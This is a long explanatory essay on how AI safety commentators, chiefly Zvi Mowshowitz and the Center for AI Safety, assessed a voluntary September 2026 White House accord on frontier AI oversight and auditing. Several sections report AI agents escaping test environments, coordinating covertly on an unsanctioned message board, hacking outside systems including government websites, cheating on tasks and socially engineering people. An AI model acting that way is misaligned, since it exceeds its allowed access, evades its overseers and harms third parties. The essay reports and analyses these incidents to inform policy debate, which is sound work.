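# How AI safety writers judged the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026

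## What the accord says and how it came to be signed

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) safety that no law requires companies to keep. President Donald Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of six American companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The text fills one page, with the signatures on a second. The companies publicly promised to control the risks of their most capable AI models, to have people inside and outside the company check those controls, and to make a board committee responsible for oversight.

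"Super Intelligence", or SI, in the accord's title is the Trump administration's new official name for AI in general, but AI safety writers use "superintelligence", one word, for AI that far exceeds human ability. The accord applies to frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, whether or not they are superintelligent in that sense.

### The summer before the signing

In July 2026 AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. (An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line.) METR, an evaluator (an organisation that tests AI models or investigates their behaviour), examined the break-in in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated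 on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that more hacks by AI agents had come to light by early August. Anthropic later disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems, and Meta disclosed a testing incident of its own, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Some of the industry's chief executives called for a slowdown. On 23 September the campaigner Andrea Miotti, in the Time article *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), asked governments to ban superintelligence instead of waiting for "another warning shot". A week later Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*,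 described the months before the accord as the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far.

The administration had already taken two steps that are easy to confuse with the accord. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order letting federal agencies examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release. Fortune (2026) reported that participation is voluntary for developers. On 4 August officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to work out how these reviews would run, and had no plans to publish the details, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). Under the accord, the companies examine themselves with help from an outsider, rather than having the government examine their models.

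### The signing

Trump and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, met technology executives over lunch at the White House on Tuesday 29 September. The Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as Trump, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI (now part of his rocket company SpaceX) and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the keynote at the company's developer conference that day. An earlier version of the story, *Read the deal* (2026), reports that Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, also met Trump with the group, but he is not among the signatories.

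Late that evening Trump posted the document on Truth Social, his social media site. He had already given reporters his view of it outside the West Wing. "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," he said, adding that the companies understood they had to police themselves. He called the accord "morally binding", a phrase with no legal meaning. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, he also compared it to a constitution and said that "the biggest people in the world" had signed it and that he had signed it as president. He suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", and said that within days, after consulting the industry, he would name someone to oversee the agreement.

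Nobody in the administration presented any of this as a step towards regulation. Earlier the same day, Trump had promised never to "stifle" AI and rejected calls for guardrails. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that, thanks to the president's leadership, the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu took Sacks's statement as a declaration that the job was done.

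The signatories differed more in how they described the accord. Amodei, the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down, called it only "a start" and told reporters that the mechanism for dealing with the risks was "still under discussion". Zuckerberg, who has kept his company out of the calls for a slowdown, simply described its contents as principles and commitments on internal controls, several layers of auditing, and boards that review what the auditors report. They disagree about whether the industry should slow down, but both could sign the accord partly because it commits nobody to a slowdown or to any later law.

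Other news did not help the case for trust. The day before, OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. While Altman was on stage, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Basu adds that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for investors contained a warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

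### The four layers

The core of the accord is its "four layers of controls and auditing" for companies that train and deploy frontier models. Mascellino summarizes them most fully.

The bottom layer consists of internal controls. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and their alignment (how far they pursue the goals their developers intend), both during training and after deployment. The risks include models that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological or chemical weapon. Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways", as Mascellino puts it.

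That clause about hacking responds directly to the summer's incidents. It concerns models that do something nobody asked for, such as leaving a test and entering a stranger's network, while the rest of the layer concerns models that do what a user asks, such as helping a terrorist design a pathogen. The reference to training also matters, because the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed started in test environments, and a rule for released products alone would not have covered them.

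Under this layer, a company must watch for dangerous capabilities, but the text sets no level at which a capability becomes too dangerous and requires no specific action, such as pausing training or withholding a model, when one does. "Unintended" is also hard to apply. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that it had told its models they were in a simulation, while a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had intended the models to hack, but not to harm real victims. The clause presumably covers such a case, but it leaves each company to decide how much protection against that kind of mistake is enough.

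The accord is also vague about whom it covers. The meaning of "frontier" changes over time, and without a cut-off a company can dispute which of its models count. The question of who is covered is most obvious for Nvidia, whose main business is chips.

The second layer is an internal team that checks whether the first layer's controls, monitoring and detection of problems work as intended, and whether the company fixes ("remediates") the problems it finds. It adds no new risks to those the first layer covers. The team's value depends on matters that the accord leaves to each company, especially whether its members answer to the same managers who want the next model out on time, and whether they can delay a release. The accord sets no time limit for fixing problems, so a team could log the same weakness in every report for a year and still be doing what the text describes.

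In the third layer, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working. An auditor ordinarily examines a company's procedures and records and judges whether the company does what it claims to do. An evaluator such as METR tests the models themselves, or reconstructs what they did when something went wrong. A company could satisfy the accord's wording with either, but a clean audit of the paperwork would tell an outsider little about what a model does when it finds an open connection to the internet.

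According to Rugaber and colleagues, companies are to "partner with" the auditor, which implies that each company picks its own. The company and the auditor are left to settle between them how independent the auditor can be when the company chooses it and presumably pays it, how much it gets to see, how often it comes back and what standard it measures against.

The top layer is an independent committee of the board of directors. It oversees the people who run the controls, receives reports from them and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they identify. On paper, this is the only layer with authority over the chief executive. In practice, that authority depends on who controls the company, a difference the accord does not address beyond the word "independent". Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta and can replace its directors.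 xAI is part of SpaceX, so its committee would presumably belong to SpaceX's board, which also oversees the rocket and satellite businesses.

The accord's four layers resemble the way a listed company checks its finances. Managers run the financial controls, an internal audit team tests them, an outside accounting firm examines the accounts, and an audit committee of the board hears from all of them. In the United States, securities law backs this arrangement, and accounting firms work to published standards. The signatories adopted the structure without the law, and the standards do not exist yet. They agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety, which is the only provision that might close the gaps in the four layers. Under that provision, the companies being audited would also write the audit standards.

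### What the text leaves out

The accord contains no penalties, even for a company that never hires an auditor or ignores the auditor's findings. It also names no enforcer, so nobody is responsible for checking whether companies comply. Trump told reporters about a committee and an overseer that might have done this, but he gave them no powers. None of the four layers has a deadline, which makes it difficult to tell a company that has broken its promise from one that is slow.

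Reports go to the company's board and not to any public authority, and the accord gives the government no role in acting on them. If an auditor found that a company's safeguards against biological misuse did not work, only the auditor, the company's staff and a few directors would learn of it under the accord. This is probably the largest difference between the accord and ordinary regulation, larger than the lack of fines, because a regulator that hears about a problem can warn others.

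The accord also raises the possibility of going beyond self-policing. Rugaber and colleagues quote it as saying, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." (Basu quotes the ending as "laws or regulations", a minor difference.) Codifying the steps would turn them from promises into legal duties. The sentence doesn't commit anyone to doing this or set a condition that would trigger it. Still, the president signed a text that allows for restrictions on the same day he spoke against them, and six companies signed it too. The signatories also stated that they were committing to the steps whether or not a law follows.

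Whether the accord changes anything depends partly on what the companies were already doing. Rugaber and colleagues observe that the companies already take some of the measures in some form or had promised them earlier. A signatory that already had internal controls, an outside evaluator and a board committee could comply without doing anything new. Others would have more to do, but the accord sets no deadline.

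### The new official name for AI

On the same day, Trump also signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes it as an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". According to Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'*, federal agencies are to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their communications, websites, reports and policy documents, while existing laws keep their wording. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) treats the order and the accord as separate documents. The order binds agencies to the new terms but places no safety duty on companies, whose conduct is the subject of the legally non-binding accord.

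The order gives the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition of the new term, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. Trump also called on Congress to write the name into law.

In practice the government uses "Super Intelligence" for everything it used to call AI. Its website SI.gov lists programmes that predate the order under the heading *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*. They include a scientific research effort from November 2025 and the Presidential SI Challenge, a competition for schoolchildren that does not involve machines smarter than humans.

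The accord's title could confuse readers because others used "superintelligence" to mean something other than chatbots. They included Miotti, who asked governments to prohibit it, and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. In a *Statement* of 24 September 2026, Aguirre responded to world leaders at the United Nations who wanted to rein in what the institute calls the superintelligence race. He welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but wanted practical solutions. Five days later, six companies signed the accord, which has almost the same word in its title but does not limit that race. Someone who read only the two headlines could easily think the accord had answered the leaders' calls.

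### The safety community

Miotti and Aguirre belong to what people in the field call the safety community: writers, researchers and organisations whose main concern is severe or catastrophic risk from AI, from an engineered pandemic to humans losing control of AI systems altogether. The community has no formal membership, and people in it disagree a good deal about remedies. Some want a ban on superintelligence, some want licensing or mandatory testing, and some work inside the companies that signed the accord because they think careful people should be among those who build the technology. The community overlaps with evaluators such as METR. Many of the accord's critics are outside it, including scholars of technology law who care more about liability for present harms than about catastrophe.

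Zvi Mowshowitz, a former trader and professional player of the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, is one of the community's most widely read commentators. In his newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, he covers each week's AI news at great length, quoting other people's reactions and arguing with them. He takes seriously the possibility that AI will cause human extinction, and judges policies largely by whether they make extinction less likely.

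The Center for AI Safety is a nonprofit research and advocacy organisation in San Francisco, directed by the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks. It became widely known in May 2023 for a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and Amodei signed that statement too. The center publishes the *AI Safety Newsletter*, which explains developments in AI safety to non-technical readers.

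## Zvi Mowshowitz: real progress, put in the administration's language

Before the accord, Mowshowitz had already separated this administration's rhetoric on AI from its proposals. In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, a long list of tasks for federal agencies, under the title *Winning the Race*, which gave people who fear a race to superintelligence reason to expect the worst. In *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, Mowshowitz (2025) asked them to look past the rhetoric to the proposals, "which are the part that matters", and judged the proposals far better than the rhetoric. The plan told agencies to support research into how models work inside and how to keep control of them, to expand the testing of models, and to tighten checks on orders for synthetic DNA, all of which safety writers had wanted for years.

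Applying the same method to the accord's text gives a case for calling it real progress, put in the administration's language. The steps below are not Mowshowitz's own words about the accord, and he is not responsible for their weak points.

### The case for the accord

Mowshowitz first sets aside Trump's comparison of the accord to a constitution, the accord's title and the new name for AI. That leaves the four layers, the promise to meet about standards and the sentence about codification.

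Some of these matter more than others to someone worried about catastrophe. Monitoring during training matters more than monitoring after release, as the summer's break-ins showed. An external auditor matters more than an internal team because the auditor's staff do not depend on the company for their careers. The clause about hacking may be the most surprising part, because it assumes that AI models do things nobody asked them to do. The meetings and the sentence about codification will matter little until somebody acts on them.

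The accord's terms "controls", "auditing" and "board committee" come from corporate finance, and few people in a business-minded White House would associate them with regulation. Most people would call an outside inspector of frontier models a guardrail, but the accord calls the inspector an auditor and lets the company do the hiring. According to the framing argument, this wording won the signature, and a request for the same inspector phrased in terms of human extinction would have failed.

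The White House may instead have accepted the four layers because they oblige nobody to do anything. It might have signed an equally non-binding promise in any wording that did not insult it. The two explanations are hard to separate so far, because the June executive order on testing models also combined friendly wording with voluntary terms for developers. A binding measure with friendly wording would show how much the wording can achieve.

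### What to subtract, and what to compare it with

Because the accord is not compulsory, the value of each layer is what it would be worth if companies carried it out, multiplied by how much the accord raises the chance that they do. Most of the discount comes from counting only that increase, since some signatories already did much of this. Most of the possible gain would come from the companies that have done least, which are probably also the least inclined to start.

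The accord could also do harm by making a law less likely. Its net value is *pV* − *dL*, where *V* is the value of full voluntary compliance, *p* is the increase in the chance of getting it, *L* is the value of a binding law, and *d* is the decrease in the chance of getting one. As a purely hypothetical example, a law might be worth five times as much as full voluntary compliance, because it would cover every developer and could stop a release, and the accord might make compliance 20 percentage points more likely. The gain would then be 0.2*V*, and a fall of only four percentage points in the chance of a law would cancel it, since 0.04 × 5*V* is also 0.2*V*.

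Nobody has good enough estimates of these quantities to settle the matter, but the sum shows where people disagree. Even if they agree on what the accord says, they can disagree about *d*. Those who see progress think *d* is around zero, or even negative, because the accord gets Washington used to the idea that outsiders should check AI companies. Those who see a setback think it is well above zero.

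The verdict also depends on what the accord is compared with. It is better than no agreement if it leads even one company to hire an auditor and does not delay a law, but it is plainly worse than a law with the same four layers. Mowshowitz called the 2025 plan "far better" than he had expected. Judged against expectations, the accord does rather well, given what Trump said about guardrails on the day he signed it. But that standard is easy to meet for anyone with a bad enough reputation, and it gets harder to meet as expectations rise.

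There are two reasons to think his method fits the accord less well than it fitted the plan. The plan gave tasks to federal agencies, which a president can order to act. Mowshowitz's worry then was that officials might take ambiguous wording too far, whereas the danger with the accord is that companies do too little, so good proposals on paper are much weaker evidence of good results than they were for the plan.

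The other reason is that Mowshowitz tried to ignore the plan's political potshots only where they had no direct bearing on its contents and on the key concerns. The accord names no enforcer, so the president's attitude is the nearest thing to enforcement it has. When Trump told reporters he was already seeing "tremendous self-policing", before any company had hired an auditor under the accord, he was in effect telling the companies how much he would ask of them. By Mowshowitz's own standard, readers can't dismiss that remark as rhetoric.

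### The hacking clause in two vocabularies

One provision shows the effect of the framing most clearly. As Mascellino summarizes it, companies should make sure that their models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways". Slashdot's *Trump Hosts AI CEOs to Discuss Safety Standards* (2026) similarly describes safeguards to keep AI systems from "accessing or hacking technical systems".

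People in the safety community described the same summer very differently. Thirteen days before the signing, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) looked back in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on the year since the book of that name came out. (So8res is the screen name of Nate Soares, who wrote the book with Eliezer Yudkowsky.) In their account, agents began "breaking loose" inside OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. They also described swarms of agents coordinating to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. Amodei (2026), who signed the accord, used some of this vocabulary in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he listed "losing control of AI systems" first among the risks he worries about.

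In that vocabulary, the clause might run like this:

> Developers should watch for loss of control, both during training and after release. Warning signs include agents that escape the environment meant to contain them, gain access or resources nobody gave them, coordinate against instructions, or hide what they are doing.

Much of the requirement stays the same in the administration's language. The company still has the duty and must monitor its models throughout training and use. An agent that enters a stranger's network violates both versions, and an engineer would set up many of the same alarms to comply with either.

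The two terms imply different causes, though. "Unintended" suggests that the outcome differed from the plan, as with an ordinary software bug, and the natural response is a patch. "Loss of control" suggests that the model was pursuing something its developers had not chosen. Patching the flaw it exploited would not fix that problem, and a more capable model might find another flaw.

The two versions also differ in what counts as a warning sign. According to METR, about 500 of the agents on the unsanctioned message board in July took no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Read narrowly, the hacking clause does not cover them, but the second version does. A company that treated the message board itself as a warning sign would have had a better chance of acting before anyone got hurt. The accord leaves room for this because the same layer asks companies to monitor alignment, a term from safety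 research that stayed in the text. A diligent company would take that to include looking for secret coordination, but a less diligent one could watch only for intrusions and still say it had done what it promised.

Yudkowsky and colleagues mention another case that fits the accord's wording badly. They write that in an incident involving Anthropic, the agents resorted to "socially engineering humans", or manipulating people to get something from them. The clause presumably applies if the agents did this to get into a technical system, but it would not cover an agent that talked someone into running an errand for it, because a person is not a technical system.

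Above all, the translation leaves out the question of speed. In the same essay, Amodei concluded that AI companies must slow down the improvement of their models' capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Someone who reads about "loss of control" may well ask whether to train the next model at all, while "unintended access" mostly prompts people to ask which setting was wrong. The omission may have been necessary, because the accord could not have raised the larger question and kept all its signatures.

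Safety writers tend to undervalue one real advantage of the official wording, which is that an auditor can check it. An auditor can tell from logs whether an agent entered a system without permission, while a finding that a company "lost control" invites an argument about what the agent was trying to do. The word "access" also helps because an auditor could count an incident as a failure under the clause without deciding whether it was hacking or what the agents' goal was. Görgen (2026) recounts such an incident in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*. A few days before the signing, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had got into websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the regulator of the American stock market.

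### The case that the language costs too much

Görgen draws the opposite conclusion from the same document. He argues that self-regulation used to be the companies' bet, and that with the president's signature it "has become state policy". This is a stronger objection than calling the accord weak. If the companies had made a weak promise alone, the government could later have called it inadequate, but now that the president has signed it, his officials have a reason to defend it even if the auditors never come.

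Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, raises a related objection in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026). He argues that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. If so, familiar words like "audit" do some harm, because a voter who hears that AI companies now have auditors may assume that the process has published standards and legal consequences.

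The order renaming AI gives critics more to object to. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) quotes Politico's description of the order as an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". Someone who accepts that description will probably see the accord and the order, signed on the same day, as parts of one campaign to make AI look both exciting and well supervised. The passage of the order that Heer (2026) reproduces in *Elon Musk, Toady* refers to "limitless opportunities" and does not mention danger.

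Heer adds that nobody outside the government has to use the new term, so a company that adopts it is showing loyalty. He notes that Elon Musk has agreed to put "SI" into the name of one of his companies. If using the official vocabulary signals loyalty, safety advocates who adopt it get their provisions in exchange for endorsing the rest of the programme, including the race.

This is an overstatement for at least one signatory. Amodei signed the accord, but about two months later he still wrote of "the risks of AI" in the sequel to his essay on slowing down. The new term also adds little content. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) points out that the order defines "Super Intelligence" by reference to the existing legal definition of AI, until Congress decides otherwise, and gives agencies no deadline for switching terms. Three days after the order, the White House website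 still had the slogan "Lead the World in AI".

The renaming order also creates a more practical problem for people like Miotti who want to prohibit superintelligence. If "super intelligence" officially means all AI, a bill to ban it sounds like a ban on everything from spam filters up. Campaigners can define the term in the bill, but they would have to keep explaining the definition in interviews. The order would cause this problem even without the accord.

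Judging by the text alone, the charge that the signatories endorsed a race seems overstated. It is harder to dispute that they endorsed self-regulation, because the accord consists almost entirely of it.

### Evidence that would decide between them

The companies will praise the accord, meet to discuss standards and publish documents about audits whether the accord is a first step or a substitute for a law. Those actions shouldn't much change anyone's view of which it is.

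Their behaviour towards legislators is more informative. Two weeks after the signing, Anthropic and OpenAI told British lawmakers that voluntary pledges were not enough (Linford, 2026, *Anthropic's call for binding AI rules marks a threshold*). That would be odd if the accord had been meant to head off regulation everywhere, since both companies signed it. But it is only moderate evidence against that motive, because Parliament cannot turn the accord into American law, and a company can ask for binding rules in London with little risk to itself in Washington. Support for a specific bill in Congress, with penalties that would apply to the company itself, would be much stronger evidence.

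Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the administration was weighing whether to turn the framework into binding regulation. A draft rule would be strong evidence for the favourable reading, and would suggest that the friendly wording had helped make binding rules possible. If officials instead cite the accord as the reason why Congress need not act, the critics are right about the harm it does. The early signs favoured the critics, since neither Vance, in the remarks that Robles reported, nor Sacks treated the accord as a step towards a law.

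Linford also notes a Reuters report that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought control over what their evaluators publish. Companies have legitimate secrets, and an auditor can still be useful if a company may remove the details of a security hole. But the favourable reading depends on unwelcome findings reaching somebody who can act on them. Under the accord, they reach a few directors, so if a company can also decide what the public learns, an external auditor loses most of its value.

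The best evidence would be a company acting against its own interest because of the accord. For example, Meta or xAI might let an outside evaluator watch a training run for the first time, or a board committee might delay a profitable model because of an auditor's report. OpenAI's decision to halt a rollout over safety concerns doesn't count, because it came the day before the signing. It also shows that a company can stop a model without the accord, which makes it harder to credit the accord with the next such decision.

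### Mowshowitz's posts later in the autumn

Mowshowitz did not adopt the administration's vocabulary. His weekly issues kept "AI" in their titles, and he treated the new name as a joke. In *AI #192* (29 October), Mowshowitz (2026) put "Artificial Intelligence" in square brackets as a section heading and added a line about fnords. In the *Illuminatus!* novels, a fnord is a word that people have learned not to see, so the joke fits an order that tells agencies not to acknowledge the old term. Five weeks later he wrote that the government "remains committed to the [AI] bit". His method practically requires judging the name separately from the four layers, so he could find the name ridiculous and the layers useful.

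Mowshowitz does not mention the accord in his opening round-ups of 29 October, 5 November, 12 November or 3 December. Because his newsletter covers each week's news, the omission is little evidence of whether he changed his mind. It does suggest that he had not come to use the accord as a reference point for judging later events.

Mowshowitz's concern about the speed of AI progress makes a promise without deadlines look worse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #193*, called it "highly scary" that Anthropic had warned investors it might imminently meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Two weeks later, in *AI #195*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought it possible, though far from certain, that superintelligent AI researchers would arrive within a year if trends continued. If that is a serious possibility, an auditor hired in 2028 may be no use. The *p* in the earlier sum should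 therefore count only compliance that comes in time, and the accord gives companies no reason to hurry.

An episode at Nvidia raises a different doubt, about the accord's top layer, the independent directors who are supposed to hold managers to account. In mid-November the company was looking for a new chief executive to replace Jensen Huang, who had signed the accord on its behalf. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reported that Trump had intervened to reinstate Huang after a sharp fall in the stock market. The dispute was not about AI safety, but directors may find their job harder if the president takes an interest in who runs the company. Supporters of the accord see Trump's signature as a source of pressure on the companies, but it could also put pressure on their boards.

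By December the discussion had moved on to legislation. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) went through five principles that Amodei had proposed for an AI law. The law would require risk assessments, require testing and auditing, put evaluators inside companies with employee-level access, set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building ever better successors), and pace frontier development more generally. The accord has rough counterparts to the first two. Embedded evaluators go well beyond its external auditor, although OpenAI had by then voluntarily agreed to some version of them. The accord has no counterpart to the speed limit or to pacing. A law like this would therefore do far more than codify the four layers, even for a signatory who had called the accord "a start".

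In the same post, Mowshowitz was most frustrated that Amodei feels obliged to open his essays with AI's great potential and the assurance that it will turn out well if everyone does their job. He complained that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and mockingly called the idea "the Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment". The accord depends on much the same theory, that competent management is enough to keep a frontier model safe. It asks companies to run good controls, check them and fix the problems they find. The next day, in *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that there was "no reason to think we could align" a superintelligence.

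## The Center for AI Safety: the signing reported to a general audience

The Center for AI Safety publishes its newsletter every second Tuesday. Issue #82 came out on the day of the signing and led with the new dialogue on AI between the United States and China, so the newsletter covered the accord in its next issue, on 13 October. In that issue, *AISN #83*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported that six American companies had signed a document "detailing voluntary commitments to AI safety practices". They named the companies and noted that "Super Intelligence" in the accord's title means AI in general. Their heading, "The White House Publishes New Accord on AI", leaves out the official term.

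The introduction reports the signing without giving a verdict, and the only limit it mentions is in the word "voluntary". The note on the title was probably the most useful sentence for the newsletter's non-technical readers. They could learn from "voluntary" that no law backs the promises, but not that the promises have no deadlines or that each company picks its own auditor.

### What the center said about earlier pledges

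The center stated its opinion much more openly in July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, voluntarily promised the Biden White House that they would search their models for dangerous abilities, let outsiders look for weaknesses, and share what they learned about safety. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* called these commitments "timely and technically well-informed" and said the center supported them as a precedent for cooperation and for binding law.

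They also objected that the companies had agreed to assess risks but not to respond in any particular way, and had not promised to hold back a model that crossed a "red line" of dangerous capability. The objection about red lines is fully accurate, but the one about responses is a little less so, because the accord does ask companies to fix the problems their checks find.

The 2023 promises were stronger on one point. OpenAI's announcement, which the center quoted, said that the companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covering much the same issues came into force. That wording implies that a law was coming, while the signatories of the accord agreed only that codification "may make sense" over time. The center also described a proposal to have experts from outside the companies write the safety standards, which the companies write themselves under the accord.

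By 2024 the center was less patient. Sixteen technology organisations had just agreed in Seoul to what amounted to responsible scaling policies. In such a policy (the name is Anthropic's), a company sets levels of dangerous capability and states what it will do when a model reaches them. Some safety advocates had made these policies a key goal. In issue #36 of its newsletter, the center wrote that they had largely achieved this goal, provided the companies followed through, but that this was not enough.

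The simplest reason was that the policies are "voluntary and unenforceable", so a company can break them without serious repercussions. The same is true of the accord, at least on paper. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reported that safety advocates do not accept a "morally binding" agreement as a substitute for an enforceable one.

This administration has pressured AI companies without waiting for a safety law. In August 2026 the Center for AI Safety warned that the government's framework for testing models, which like the accord was officially voluntary, might turn out to be mandatory. Officials had already tried to restrict access to frontier models, first through a supply chain risk designation and then through export controls. So a company that embarrassed the president by ignoring the accord might suffer for it, but it couldn't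 know that in advance, and a company the White House favoured could probably ignore the accord without consequences.

The center's other main reason was that commercial pressure can erode safety practices even at companies with the best intentions. The accord partly addresses this, since the internal team, the auditor and the board committee are there to notice when managers cut corners. But the company employs the team and presumably pays the auditor, and directors usually answer to shareholders. The pressure has also grown. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it went public in November, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

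The center did see some use for voluntary policies as one part of "defense in depth", the practice of stacking imperfect safeguards so that one catches what another misses. The accord's four layers look like such a stack, but stacking works well only if the safeguards fail for different reasons. Suppose, for illustration, that each layer misses a given problem three times in ten. If the misses are independent, all four layers miss it together less than 1 per cent of the time (0.3⁴ ≈ 0.008). But if pressure from a looming product launch makes all four fail together in one case in ten, the overall failure rate rises to about 11 per cent, and improving the layers' performance in the other cases cannot bring it below 10. If the center was right about profit, the accord's layers share a cause of failure that a regulator would not, though a regulator has other weaknesses.

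In 2024 the center wanted binding law, and it thought chips were a promising place to start. Training a frontier model takes a lot of scarce computing power, so legal duties on the companies that design, make and rent out the chips would let governments see who is building what, and enforce rules. This makes Nvidia's signature on the accord a little odd. Nvidia could do more than any other company to make such a system work, but it promised internal controls and audits, and the four layers contain nothing about where its chips go.

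One of the center's 2024 arguments applies less easily to the accord. The center had advised campaigners to stop putting most of their political energy into scaling policies, because the returns had been diminishing since the 2023 commitments. That advice would apply to the accord only if campaigners now spent years trying to hold six companies to it, and the center was putting its own effort elsewhere.

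### Team Human

In *AISN #81*, the issue that reported the accord, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) also covered the launch of Team Human, which they described as a public movement demanding an international agreement to slow down AI. The launch came as attention to the risks of AI was growing. On 9 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon had announced his resignation from Anthropic over fears that AI could cause human extinction, and his post went viral. Hiscott and Hendrycks reported that calls for a slowdown from the heads of frontier AI companies had drawn still more attention to the risk.

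Visitors to Team Human's website, *#TeamHuman*, can sign a two-sentence statement calling for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The campaign's public faces are online video creators with more than 300 million subscribers between them, including Mark Rober and the science channel Kurzgesagt. The center is to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels, so its newsletter was reporting on a campaign that the center takes part in.

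The Team Human campaign argues that a company or country that slows down alone falls behind, so it wants the United States, China and other major nations to slow down together. A watchdog modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which verifies that countries keep their nuclear commitments, would check compliance. Governments would track AI chips as they track the ingredients of nuclear weapons, and could restrict how and when companies build new systems.

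This addresses a problem that the accord does not. Auditors could find every control in good order at all six companies while the companies raced each other as fast as before. But the two approaches are compatible. A company could honour the accord during a slowdown, and international inspectors would want much of the monitoring that the accord's first layer describes.

The campaign also has weaknesses. Its petition does not bind governments, just as the accord does not bind companies, and the historical precedents on the website vary in how well they fit AI. Countries did cooperate to eradicate smallpox and ban ozone-depleting chemicals, but nobody had a reason to keep smallpox, and manufacturers could find substitutes for the chemicals. Slowing down AI would mean giving up something that governments and companies badly want. Nuclear weapons are the closest parallel, and several countries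 built them despite the treaty.

Felix Choussat and Adam Khoja think the obstacle to a slowdown is political rather than technical. In an article that the Center for AI Safety summarized in August, they argued that existing technology would be enough to implement one. Team Human accordingly appeals to voters, and cites a poll in which 68 per cent backed a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.

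The midterm elections in November gave that strategy some support. A political action committee that backs candidates who favour regulating AI and data centres won all six races it spent money on. But Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, thought it unclear how much AI had affected the congressional results. In one poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but a higher share named other issues, such as government corruption and the cost of living. Voters who object to a local data centre may also have no opinion on a treaty with China.

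If governments never agree, the center's researchers see another possible way to slow the AI race. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper the center published in 2025, predicted that countries would threaten to attack each other's most aggressive AI projects once they understood the danger. In June 2026 the center publicized a companion argument that developers may become more cautious if they fear that an adversary has secretly turned their AI against them. Both are grim ways to slow the race, and a miscalculated threat could start a war, but neither depends on a company keeping its word.

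### The dispute over strategy, and the statement on Anthropic

Issue #85 also covered an argument within the safety community, which Hiscott and Hendrycks described as a choice between convincing AI developers to stop advancing capabilities and making sure that the developers considered most responsible are in the lead. Their introduction presents both positions without endorsing either.

Those who want a responsible developer in front generally reason that somebody will build these systems anyway, and that a careful company with a lead can spend time on safety and governments will listen to it. Their opponents reply that the careful company has to keep racing to hold its lead, which adds to the pressure it warns about. The two sides disagree largely about whether a company will keep its promises once it succeeds. Audits under the accord could in principle help settle this by showing which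 company deserves the lead, but the findings go to each company's own board, so outsiders can't compare them.

A reader can accept part of each position. Writing about Anthropic in October, Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that one can be the best of the alternatives and still "insufficient to meet the moment".

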